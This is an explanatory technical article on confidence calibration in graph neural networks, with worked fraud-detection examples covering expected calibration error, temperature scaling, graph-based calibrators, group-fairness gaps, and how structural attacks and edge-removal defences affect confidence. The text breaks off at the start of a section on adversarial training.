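# Calibrated confidence in graph neural networks under adversarial attack and group bias

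## Graph models, confidence, attacks and group bias

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). It predicts something about each node from the node's own features and those of the nodes connected to it. Researchers and companies use GNNs to recommend products, screen molecules for new drugs, forecast traffic and detect financial fraud.

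A GNN gives a probability with each prediction. *HoTS* (Tae, Hwang and Lee, 2026), a paper on correcting these probabilities, lists three uses for them: ranking predictions, passing uncertain nodes to a human reviewer and controlling risk. All three depend on the probability matching how often the model is right. An attacker can break that match by altering the graph, and so can a bias that makes the model less reliable for some groups of nodes than for others. Defences exist against both problems, but their designers often judge them by accuracy or equal treatment, neither of which measures confidence.

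### From a payment network to a probability

A payment network can be represented as a graph in which each account is a node and each payment between two accounts is an edge. Analysts have labelled some accounts fraudulent or legitimate, and the model has to label the rest, a task called node classification. Fraud detection suits this task well because fraudsters work in rings and share devices, addresses and payment cards, as Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*. The evidence is often in the connections between accounts rather than in any single account's record.

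A GNN picks up this evidence through message passing, the step in which each node updates its representation by combining those of its neighbours. A representation is a list of numbers, which at the start is just the node's features. One simple update takes an average:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \frac{1}{|N(v)|+1} \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} h_u^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $l$ rounds, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The graph convolutional network, one of the most widely used designs, also adjusts each neighbour's weight for how many connections each of the two nodes has. *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes other designs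 that take the maximum over the neighbours or learn how to combine them. Each round brings in information from one step further away, so after three rounds a node's representation depends on accounts up to three payments away.

The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

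A toy example shows how much the neighbours matter. Suppose the only feature is the share of an account's payments that customers dispute. One account has a share of 0.1, and its three trading partners have 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so the average over all four is 0.6. The trained model multiplies this average by 7 to get the fraud logit, and its logit for "legitimate" is always 2.8. The logits are 4.2 and 2.8, so the softmax gives fraud a probability of 0.80. With the account's own feature alone, the probability would have been 0.11.

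Confidence is the probability the model gives to the class it predicts. In a two-class task, the score is the probability the model gives to the positive class, here fraud. For this account both are 0.80. If an account has a score of 0.10, the model predicts "legitimate" with a confidence of 0.90.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

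$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. The idea comes from weather forecasting, as Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, recount, and it applies only to a long run of cases. One dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain.

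Calibration of the score is stricter than calibration of the confidence. It requires that 80% of all accounts with a fraud score of 0.8 are fraudulent, and likewise for every other score. Suppose a model gives half the accounts a score of 0.8, and 90% of those are fraudulent. It gives the other half a score of 0.2, and 30% of those are fraudulent. Its confidence in the predicted class is always 0.8, and its predictions are right 80% of the time, since 90% and 70% average to 80%. Its confidence is therefore calibrated, even though every fraud score is ten points too low.

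The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) still treats as a standard diagnostic. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

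$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. The ten invented accounts below are enough for a calculation by hand.

| Account | Fraud score | Prediction | Confidence | Truth | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | fraud | 0.95 | fraud | yes |
| 2 | 0.95 | fraud | 0.95 | legitimate | no |
| 3 | 0.10 | legitimate | 0.90 | legitimate | yes |
| 4 | 0.10 | legitimate | 0.90 | legitimate | yes |
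| 5 | 0.10 | legitimate | 0.90 | fraud | no |
| 6 | 0.20 | legitimate | 0.80 | legitimate | yes |
| 7 | 0.70 | fraud | 0.70 | fraud | yes |
| 8 | 0.35 | legitimate | 0.65 | legitimate | yes |
| 9 | 0.40 | legitimate | 0.60 | fraud | no |
| 10 | 0.45 | legitimate | 0.55 | legitimate | yes |

With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so the two bins run from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1. The upper bin holds accounts 1 to 6. Their average confidence is 0.90, but four of the six predictions are right, so accuracy is 0.667 and the model is overconfident by 0.233. The lower bin holds accounts 7 to 10. Their average confidence is 0.625 and their accuracy is 0.75, so the model is slightly underconfident, by 0.125. Weighting these gaps by each bin's share of the accounts gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.19.

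### What ECE misses

The result depends on the bins, even when the model and data stay the same. If all ten predictions go into one bin, average confidence is 0.79, accuracy is 0.70 and the ECE drops to 0.09. With bins 0.05 wide, it rises to 0.35. Wide bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, while narrow bins hold so few predictions that each bin's accuracy is largely down to chance. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) add in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that neural networks tend to make most of their predictions at high confidence, so one or two bins often determine the ECE. They also found that the ranking of methods for correcting confidence changed drastically with the choice of calibration measure.

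Chance also pushes ECE upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 80% confidence, it will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and any other result adds to the error. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the binned estimate is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Bins that each hold the same number of predictions reduce this bias, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). However, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proof that, for a squared version of the error, no estimator can be reliable on finite data without further assumptions. A single ECE value therefore means little on its own. ECE is most useful for comparing models on the same nodes with the same bins, and small differences on small test sets deserve little weight.

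Errors in different groups can cancel too. A bin might hold 100 accounts at 80% confidence, half held by women and half by men. If the model is right for 95% of one group and 65% of the other, accuracy over the whole bin is 80% and the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though confidence is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes a diagram that reveals this by plotting subgroups separately within each bin, but calls it uncommon. The same problem can arise in graphs without any social grouping. Tae and colleagues point out that two nodes with identical logits can have different chances of a correct prediction, depending on how many of their neighbours belong to the same class.

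With more than two classes, ECE also uses only the largest predicted probability. Nixon and colleagues tested a correction that replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin on held-out data. On the image collection ImageNet, it cut ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error measured class by class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181, so most of the apparent improvement was specific to ECE.

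A calibrated model can be useless. If 1% of accounts are fraudulent, a model that gives every account a fraud score of 0.01 predicts "legitimate" every time with 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but it never finds a fraud. Bahi notes that fraud is often well under 1% of activity, so this example is realistic.

Two other measures catch such failures better because they also depend on how well a model tells cases apart. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as one or zero. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, so confident errors raise it sharply. The ten accounts above have a Brier score of 0.255 and an NLL of 0.81. A model that gave every account a score of 0.5 would do slightly better on both, with 0.25 and 0.69, even though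 the predictions in the table are 70% accurate. Accounts 2 and 5, the two confident errors, contribute about two thirds of the NLL.

However, both measures mix calibration with the ability to separate the classes. Silva Filho and colleagues work through ten cases with a Brier score of 0.71, using the version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. Of that total, 0.19 comes from miscalibration and 0.52 from giving the same probabilities to cases of different classes. A lower Brier score could come from an improvement in either part, so on its own it is not evidence of better calibration.

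### Attacks on a graph

Fraudsters can exploit the averaging that helps a GNN find fraud. The owner of the earlier account with a fraud score of 0.80 cannot erase past payments but can make new ones, and each payment to an account with no disputes adds a zero to the average. Three such payments lower the average from 0.6 to 0.34 and change the prediction to "legitimate" with a confidence of 0.60. After eight, the average is 0.2 and the model is as confident in the wrong answer, at 0.80, as it was in the right one. Bahi calls this behaviour camouflage and lists it among the main reasons why standard GNNs do poorly on fraud.

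This is a structural attack: it adds or removes a limited number of edges to change what a model outputs. A feature attack changes the data attached to nodes instead, for example by filling in an account profile so that it resembles a legitimate one. In both cases the limit is the attack budget. Bahi writes the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G, \Delta)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

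where $G$ is the original graph, $f_\theta$ the model, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss the attacker wants to raise, and $\mathcal{B}(G, \Delta)$ the set of graphs within $\Delta$ changes of the original. With a budget of two new payments, the fraudster in the example gets only as far as a tie. Results on robustness are hard to compare unless the budgets match, since almost any model fails if the attacker can rewrite enough of the graph. The loss matters as well. Most attacks aim at wrong predictions, but a calibration attack changes confidence and keeps the predicted class the same.

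Attacks also differ in timing. A test-time attack alters the input to a trained model, as the fraudster's payments did. A training-time attack, or poisoning, alters the graph from which the model learns, and so changes its weights. The distinction is less clear in many GNN experiments because they use one fixed graph for both stages, so an edge added before training is still there at test time.

Nettack, a well-known attack, changes edges and features around one chosen node and, as Bahi summarises it, can flip that node's prediction with very few changes. Metattack, also well known, poisons the training graph to lower accuracy across all nodes. Bahi also cautions that many attacks assume the adversary can change any edge, which real adversaries may not be able to do. For example, a fraudster can open accounts and send money but cannot add payments between two strangers.

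### Bias between groups of nodes

A model can treat groups differently even without an attack. Researchers measure bias between groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race. Removing this attribute from graph data does not solve the problem, because people often connect with others who share it. Message passing then makes the representations within each group more alike, so the model can pick up the attribute indirectly.

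Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, use two common measures. The statistical parity gap, also known as the demographic parity gap, is the difference between two groups in the rate of positive predictions:

$$\Delta_{\text{SP}} = \big|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1)\big|$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among nodes that truly belong to the positive class:

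$$\Delta_{\text{EO}} = \big|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, s=0) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, s=1)\big|$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true class and $s$ the group. In the payment network, the parity gap compares how often the model flags each group's accounts, and the equal opportunity gap compares how much of each group's fraud it catches. Neither gap isolates false accusations, which honest account holders probably care about most.

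On the German credit dataset, Wang and colleagues measured a parity gap of 29 percentage points for a plain neural network that ignores edges and 35 points for a graph convolutional network. The equal opportunity gap rose from 19 to 25 points. On a second credit dataset, both gaps grew by only about one point, so how much bias the graph adds depends on the data.

### Equal accuracy, equal parity, different confidence

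Both gaps, like accuracy, are calculated from predicted classes without using confidence. For example, two hypothetical models classify the same 200 accounts, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, with 20 fraudulent accounts in each group. The models make identical predictions. In group A they flag 30 accounts, 15 of them fraudulent, and in group B they flag 10, 5 of them fraudulent. Each model therefore makes 20 errors in each group. The models differ only in confidence, with Model 1 assigning 0.80 to every prediction and Model 2 assigning 0.99.

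| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Statistical parity gap | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confidence of every prediction | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |

Model 1 is perfectly calibrated and passes a test of group calibration, which measures calibration within each group, but it is still unfair by both gaps. The parity gap could also disappear without changing either model's ECE. This would happen if the models flagged 20 accounts in each group and still made 40 errors in total. Temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's logits by a fitted number, could turn Model 2 into Model 1 without changing any predictions.

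Suppose the payment company acts automatically on any prediction above 95% confidence and sends the rest to an analyst. With Model 1, all 200 accounts go to the analyst, who has a chance to catch the 40 errors. With Model 2, the company acts on all 200 predictions automatically, so it freezes 20 legitimate accounts and clears 20 fraudulent ones without review.

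## Why confidence is wrong before any attack, and the usual repairs

Model 2 was overconfident, as most deep neural networks are. Shallow GNNs are usually underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies. A payment company with an underconfident model wastes analysts' time on cases the model already got right. The gap between confidence and accuracy also varies between nodes, so most repairs designed for graphs adjust each node's confidence separately.

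### Underconfidence in shallow models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, tested the graph convolutional network (GCN) and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They used four citation graphs, where nodes are papers, edges are citations and classes are research fields. Both models were underconfident on all four graphs, with accuracy exceeding confidence in most bins. With 20 labelled papers per field on Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers, the GCN's ECE was 0.135. Four other GNN designs were also underconfident. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of the cause is limited.

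Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, found the same tendency on most of seven graphs, while an image classifier they trained for comparison was overconfident. The exception was a graph of physicists linked by joint papers, on which the GCN's ECE was only 0.5%. Within a graph, labelled training nodes and their direct neighbours were better calibrated, as were nodes whose neighbours had the same predicted class. Nodes less confident than their neighbours were worse calibrated. However, the measure behind these node-level findings assigns each node the error of its whole confidence bin, so a group of nodes can look badly calibrated just because its confidence values fall in bins with high error.

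### Depth, labels and the final layer

A network trained to minimise NLL can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits, even after its accuracy has stopped improving. The loss on a correct prediction is 0.22 at 80% confidence and 0.01 at 99%. *Moderate Message Passing Improves Calibration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this happens in GNNs that combine many messages, whether because they are deep or because they have many labelled nodes. It also argues that the class probabilities in a shallow GNN are too close together because each node receives information from a small neighbourhood.

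In a comparison of two-layer and three-layer models trained with the same settings, the third layer cut the GCN's ECE on Cora, with 20 labels per class, from 13.5% to 4.8%. On some graphs, the three-layer model was overconfident. Confidence also rose with the number of labels. The theory offered for these results is less convincing. According to it, probabilities become extreme because of over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the representations of different nodes nearly identical. But identical representations only imply identical predictions, which could all have low confidence. A third layer also adds both weights and a round of message passing, so the experiment cannot show which of the two raised confidence.

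More labels do not always bring confidence closer to accuracy, either. Wang, Liu and colleagues raised the number of labels per class from 20 to 60 on CoraFull, a citation graph with 70 classes. The GCN's accuracy rose from 60% to 67%, but its ECE also rose, from 19.9% to 23.4%. If nearly all of that error was underconfidence, confidence rose about half as much as accuracy.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, point to weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. They show that in one training step, decay in the final layer acts like dividing the logits by

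$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \eta\lambda}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, $\tau$ is only 1.00005, so the effect matters only if it builds up over many steps. A second result describes where training ends. The final layer has one column of weights per class, and at the optimum the column for class $i$ is

$$W_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\sum_{u \,\in\, \text{class } i} (1 - s_{u,i})\, h_u \;-\; \sum_{v \,\notin\, \text{class } i} s_{v,i}\, h_v\Big)$$

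where the sums run over training nodes, $h_u$ is the representation of node $u$ and $s_{u,i}$ is the probability the model gives it for class $i$. Each column is therefore a prototype, built by adding representations from its own class and subtracting those from other classes. Weaker decay allows larger weights and pushes the prototypes further apart, which widens the gaps between logits.

SCAR, the repair based on this analysis, weakens the decay in the final layer only. After training, it also moves each node's representation partway towards the prototype of its predicted class, and moves it further if the node is not next to a labelled one. Together these steps cut the GCN's ECE on Cora from 13.5% to 3.4%. Changing the decay in every layer improved calibration less and reduced accuracy.

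In both accounts, two-layer models leave the gaps between logits too small, but the accounts conflict on depth. Huang, Xu and colleagues also tested GCNII, a deep GNN with shortcuts between layers, and measured an ECE of 35.5% on Cora. SCAR cut this to 9.8%. Since SCAR works by raising confidence, the deep model must have been mostly underconfident, so depth alone does not make a GNN overconfident. Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation either. Developers commonly use it for image classifiers, which are still overconfident, and weight decay does not explain why a third layer changed the result when the settings stayed the same.

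Averaging may be another cause, since an average does not record how many neighbours went into it. *GETS* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports an ECE of 22.6% for an uncorrected GCN on Cora and 13.3% on Pubmed, another citation graph. GIN, which adds up neighbours' representations instead of averaging them, had an ECE of 3.6% on Cora and 1.4% on Pubmed. But GIN did worse than the GCN on several other graphs, so this is weak evidence at best that averaging is a cause.

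### Changing the training labels

Wang, Yang and colleagues correct confidence during training with adaptive label smoothing. Ordinary training asks the model to give the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing replaces these targets with

$$y'_k = (1-\epsilon)\, y_k + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is the original target for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05, which discourages extreme confidence. With $\epsilon = -0.1$ they become 1.05 and −0.05. No probability can reach these values, but they push the logits apart and so raise confidence. The adaptive part is an extra term that shrinks as training goes on. The developer has to choose the sign of $\epsilon$, and therefore needs to know whether the model is over- or underconfident. Wang, Yang and colleagues tuned the settings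 separately for each dataset and number of labels.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling puts a positive number $T$, the temperature, into the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 raises confidence, and one above 1 lowers it. The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise NLL on labelled nodes kept out of training, called calibration nodes. The account from the earlier example had a logit of 4.2 for fraud and 2.8 for "legitimate":

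| Temperature | Scaled logits | Probability of fraud | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 4.2 and 2.8 | 0.80 | fraud |
| 0.5 | 8.4 and 5.6 | 0.94 | fraud |
| 2 | 2.1 and 1.4 | 0.67 | fraud |

The prediction stays the same because dividing two numbers by the same positive number cannot change which is larger.

Temperature scaling removes much of the error in two-layer models. On Cora it cut the GCN's ECE from 13.5% to 4.9%. But Wang, Yang and colleagues found that with three-layer models it raised ECE from 4.8% to 10.6% on Cora and from 6.7% to 19.9% on Citeseer, another citation graph. They attribute this to some nodes being overconfident and others underconfident, so that no single temperature could suit both. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not a doubling or tripling of the error, because setting $T = 1$ would have left ECE unchanged. The fitting procedure may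 have failed, or minimising NLL may have raised ECE.

A single temperature can also hide large errors on a graph that has not been attacked. *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (Huang, 2026) reports results on two graphs of Amazon products. After temperature scaling, nodes three or more steps from the nearest labelled node were still overconfident by 16 to 27 percentage points.

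### Corrections that use the graph

Tae and colleagues derived how the right temperature should depend on a node's neighbours. In their simplified model, every node has the same number of neighbours, $d$, and the right temperature is

$$T = \frac{\sigma^2}{\rho\,(1 + d\,\tilde{h})}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the features and $\rho$ measures how far apart the classes are. $\tilde{h}$ is the share of neighbours in the node's own class, rescaled so that 1 means all of them and 0 means no more than chance. With two classes and four neighbours, the bracket equals 5 if all four neighbours belong to the node's class. If only two do, it equals 1, and the right temperature is five times as high. We can't tell from the model's logits which case applies, so a correction that uses only the logits has to use a compromise temperature for both.

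CaGCN, the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, trains a second GCN to produce a positive temperature for each node from the logits of that node and its neighbours. Two nodes with identical logits can therefore get different confidence if one has neighbours like itself and the other does not. The design assumes that neighbouring nodes in a well-calibrated model have similar confidence. As evidence, Wang, Liu and colleagues showed that ordinary temperature scaling reduced the differences in confidence across edges, by 28% on Cora. Some of that reduction is probably automatic, because raising confidence pushes many values close to 1.

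GATS, from Hsu and colleagues, builds in the patterns they had found:

$$T_i = T_0 + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{m=1}^{H} \text{softplus}\Big(\omega\,\delta_i + \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\,\gamma_j\,\tau_j^{(m)}\Big)$$

$T_0$ corrects the general underconfidence, and $\delta_i$ is the node's confidence minus its neighbours' average. The inner sum covers the node and its neighbours, each of which contributes a number $\tau_j$ computed from its logits. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger for neighbours with similar logits. The factor $\gamma_j$ takes one learned value for labelled training nodes, another for their direct neighbours, and 1 for all other nodes. Softplus outputs are always positive, and the formula averages over $H = 8$ versions of the calculation. GATS fits only 60 parameters on Cora.

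DCGC changes the edge weights instead of choosing a temperature. In the payment example, if the account's three trading partners count double, the average dispute share rises from 0.60 to 0.67, and the probability of fraud rises from 0.80 to 0.87. In principle, reweighting can also change the predicted class, because it alters the logits themselves.

GETS, from Zhuang and colleagues, combines seven calibrators, each a small GNN trained on a different combination of a node's logits, features and degree (its number of neighbours). Another network picks two of the seven for each node and sets their weights. Before including degree, Zhuang and colleagues grouped nodes by degree instead of confidence and measured ECE in each group. Even after correction with CaGCN, the error varied with degree. It was higher for high-degree nodes on some graphs and for low-degree nodes on others.

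### Results on clean graphs

Huang, Xu and colleagues report results for all these methods on the same graphs. The table shows ECE in percent for a two-layer GCN with 20 labels per class.

| Method | Cora | Pubmed | CoraFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.5 | 5.9 | 19.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| CaGCN | 4.0 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| GATS | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Adaptive label smoothing | 4.3 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
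| DCGC | 3.9 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| GETS | 3.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| SCAR | 3.4 | 3.8 | 7.0 |

Every method helps on Cora and CoraFull, but the table does not show which is best. CaGCN, GATS, DCGC and GETS differ on Cora by less than the typical variation between runs. The first three rows repeat figures from the original CaGCN paper, so they do not independently confirm its results. Adaptive label smoothing also does worse on Pubmed here (6.5%) than in its own paper (3.8%).

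Other comparisons give different rankings. Hsu and colleagues found that CaGCN was worse than temperature scaling on Cora (5.3% against 3.9%) and worse than no correction on a graph of computer scientists. Huang ran twelve calibrators on seven graphs, and both CaGCN and GETS ranked below temperature scaling on ECE, NLL and Brier score. GATS ranked first on ECE. Huang did not retune GETS for this comparison, so poor settings may partly explain its low rank.

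The number of calibration nodes probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang, Liu and colleagues fitted CaGCN on 500 nodes, while Huang had 134 on Cora. When Huang reduced the calibration sets on three citation graphs, none of the node-by-node methods tested beat temperature scaling once the set had fewer than about 100 nodes. Larger sets can justify a more complex method. On a citation graph of 169,000 papers, with about 17,000 used for calibration, Zhuang and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.9% without correction, 9.2% with temperature scaling and 1.9% with GETS. On Cora, temperature scaling and GETS both reached 2.3%.

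Temperature scaling is hard to improve on much for small graphs. Huang's own method, a formula with twelve fitted numbers, lowered average ECE from 2.14% to 1.89%. It also reduced overconfidence on the distant Amazon products, but only to between 8 and 18 points.

### When the graph changes

All these corrections assume that the graph used to fit them resembles the graph they are later applied to. The benchmarks satisfy this assumption because they draw calibration and test nodes at random from the same unaltered graph. An attacker can violate the assumption even if the fitted temperature was perfect.

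Suppose the payment company finds that its model is right 94% of the time when the two logits are 1.4 apart. The uncorrected confidence is 0.80, so the company fits a temperature of 0.5, which raises the confidence to 0.94. The eight payments from the earlier attack then change the fraudster's logits to 1.4 for fraud and 2.8 for legitimate. The logits are still 1.4 apart, so the model calls the account legitimate with a confidence of 0.94.

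The temperature was fitted to how often predictions with that gap were right before the attack, and the attack has changed which accounts have that gap. If a fifth of the accounts with this gap are now disguised fraudsters, the model is wrong about all of them and right about 94% of the rest. Its accuracy falls to 75%, but its confidence stays at 94%. Without the temperature correction, its confidence would have been 80%, much closer to its actual accuracy. A temperature below 1, which corrects underconfidence, also raises the model's confidence in the errors an attack causes.

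Using the graph to set the temperature does not necessarily help, because the attacker has changed the graph too. The fraudster's eight new neighbours all look legitimate and so agree with the wrong prediction. A calibrator that has learned to raise confidence when neighbours agree will make that prediction even more confident. If one of the eight is a labelled account, the fraudster is now also next to a training node, and GATS will apply the factor it learned for such nodes. The formula from Tae and colleagues would give a higher temperature, since few of the neighbours share the account's true class. But the company does not know the true class and has to estimate that share with a model that uses the same altered graph.

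The company may not notice any of this. If the attack happens after training and affects only a few accounts, the calibration nodes keep their old logits and their ECE stays low. If the attacker alters the graph before the company fits the temperature, some calibration nodes may change too, but a single temperature reflects the average damage across them rather than the damage to the targeted accounts. To correct the confidence of disguised accounts, the company would need true labels for a representative sample of them, but its model has classified them as legitimate.

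## How defences that protect accuracy can leave errors confident

The payment company could also use a defence designed to stop attacks from changing its model's predictions. But even a good defence lets some new errors through, and the model becomes overconfident unless its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

Suppose a defended model classifies 1,000 accounts with an accuracy of 85% and a mean confidence of 86%. An attack lowers its accuracy to 75%, while an undefended model would have dropped to 55%, so the defence has prevented 200 errors. But if mean confidence stays at 86%, the ECE is at least 0.11 for any choice of bins, because the average size of the gaps cannot be smaller than the size of the average gap:

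$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big| \;\ge\; \Big|\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big)\Big| = |0.75 - 0.86| = 0.11$$

The harm depends on which predictions are wrong. Suppose half of them have a confidence of 97% and half have 75%, and the company acts automatically on any prediction above 95%.

| Where the 100 new errors fall | Errors at 97% confidence | Errors at 75% confidence | ECE |
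|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 20 | 130 | 0.01 |
| All at 75% | 20 | 230 | 0.11 |
| Half in each group | 70 | 180 | 0.11 |
| All at 97% | 120 | 130 | 0.11 |

In the last row the company makes six times as many automatic errors as before the attack. Accuracy and ECE are the same as in the second row, where all the new errors go to an analyst.

This example assumes that confidence stays the same under attack. Whether it does in practice depends on how the defence works.

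### Removing suspicious edges

Attackers tend to connect nodes that have little in common, because such edges change a node's average the most. GNN-Jaccard, an early defence, therefore deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. For features that are either present or absent, such as the words in a paper, it uses the Jaccard similarity

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|F_u \cap F_v|}{|F_u \cup F_v|}$$

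where $F_u$ is the set of features that node $u$ has. GNNGuard, another early defence, compares the nodes' representations instead and gives dissimilar neighbours less weight in message passing.

A similarity filter can make a wrong prediction more confident. The fraudster from the earlier example had a dispute share of 0.1 and three trading partners with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the company deletes every edge between accounts whose shares differ by more than 0.4, it removes the edges to all three partners, which were the only evidence of fraud. The fraudster's eight new payments went to accounts with a share of 0, so those edges remain.

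| Graph | Prediction without the filter | Prediction with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | fraud, 0.80 | legitimate, 0.89 |
| After eight new payments | legitimate, 0.80 | legitimate, 0.94 |

If the fraudster's own dispute share were 0.9, the filter would keep the three partners and delete all eight new payments, and the prediction would be correct with a confidence of 0.94. So the method depends on genuine neighbours being alike. They usually are in citation graphs, but not when fraudsters camouflage themselves.

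With an averaging GNN, the filter can also remove 18 of an account's 20 neighbours without changing the confidence if the average happens to stay the same, even though the prediction is then based on much less evidence.

### Kernel-complexity edge removal

More recent work scores edges by their effect on a bound from learning theory. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, introduced the method, and Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, tested it on a larger graph. It first averages features across edges and scales each node's result to length 1, which gives a vector $\tilde{x}_i$. It then compares every pair of nodes:

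$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^\top \tilde{x}_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(\tilde{x}_i^\top \tilde{x}_j)\big)}{2\pi}$$

This number is largest when two nodes look the same after averaging. From the matrix $H$ of all these comparisons, the method computes the graph kernel complexity:

$$\text{GKC} = \frac{2\, y^\top H^{-1} y}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes and $y$ holds their labels as numbers. Most true labels are unknown, so the method clusters the nodes and uses the clusters as substitute labels. Complexity is high when nodes with similar features have different labels. For two nodes with $\tilde{x}_1^\top \tilde{x}_2 = 0.9$, the complexity is 2.3 if both labels are 1, but 17.5 if one is 1 and the other is −1. When an attacker adds an edge between nodes of different classes, it blends their features, which tends to raise the complexity.

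An edge's score is the absolute change in complexity when that edge is deleted. The method removes the highest-scoring edges, and the developer uses validation nodes to choose what share to remove, from 10% to 90%.

The theory only partly supports this rule. It gives an upper bound on a GNN's expected error that grows with the graph's complexity, so a less complex graph is better. But an edge's score measures only how much removing it would change the complexity, so an edge can score highly because removing it would make the graph more complex. Jia, Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments, in which Metattack raised edge scores and removing the highest-scoring edges restored accuracy.

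The table shows accuracy in percent when Metattack could change up to 25% of the edges.

| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN | GNN-Jaccard | GNNGuard | Kernel complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.7 | 53.1 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 83.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.5 | 57.6 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 71.9 |
| Pubmed | 85.7 | 46.1 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 86.5 |

Kernel-complexity removal recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, but Metattack was not designed to get around it. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) tailored attacks to each defence, and almost half of the defences then did worse than an undefended GCN. An attacker who knows the scoring rule could look for harmful edges with low scores. Only a certificate, a proof that covers every attack within a budget, could rule this out.

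On the citation graph of 169,000 papers, a different attack with a 10% budget reduced the method's accuracy from 69.3% on the unaltered graph to 58.6%, a loss about as large as the one in the invented example. The accuracy figures do not show whether confidence also fell. The rule for deleting edges does not involve confidence, which depends on how the GNN then trains on the remaining edges.

### Adversarial training

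Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in training:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G,\Delta)} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

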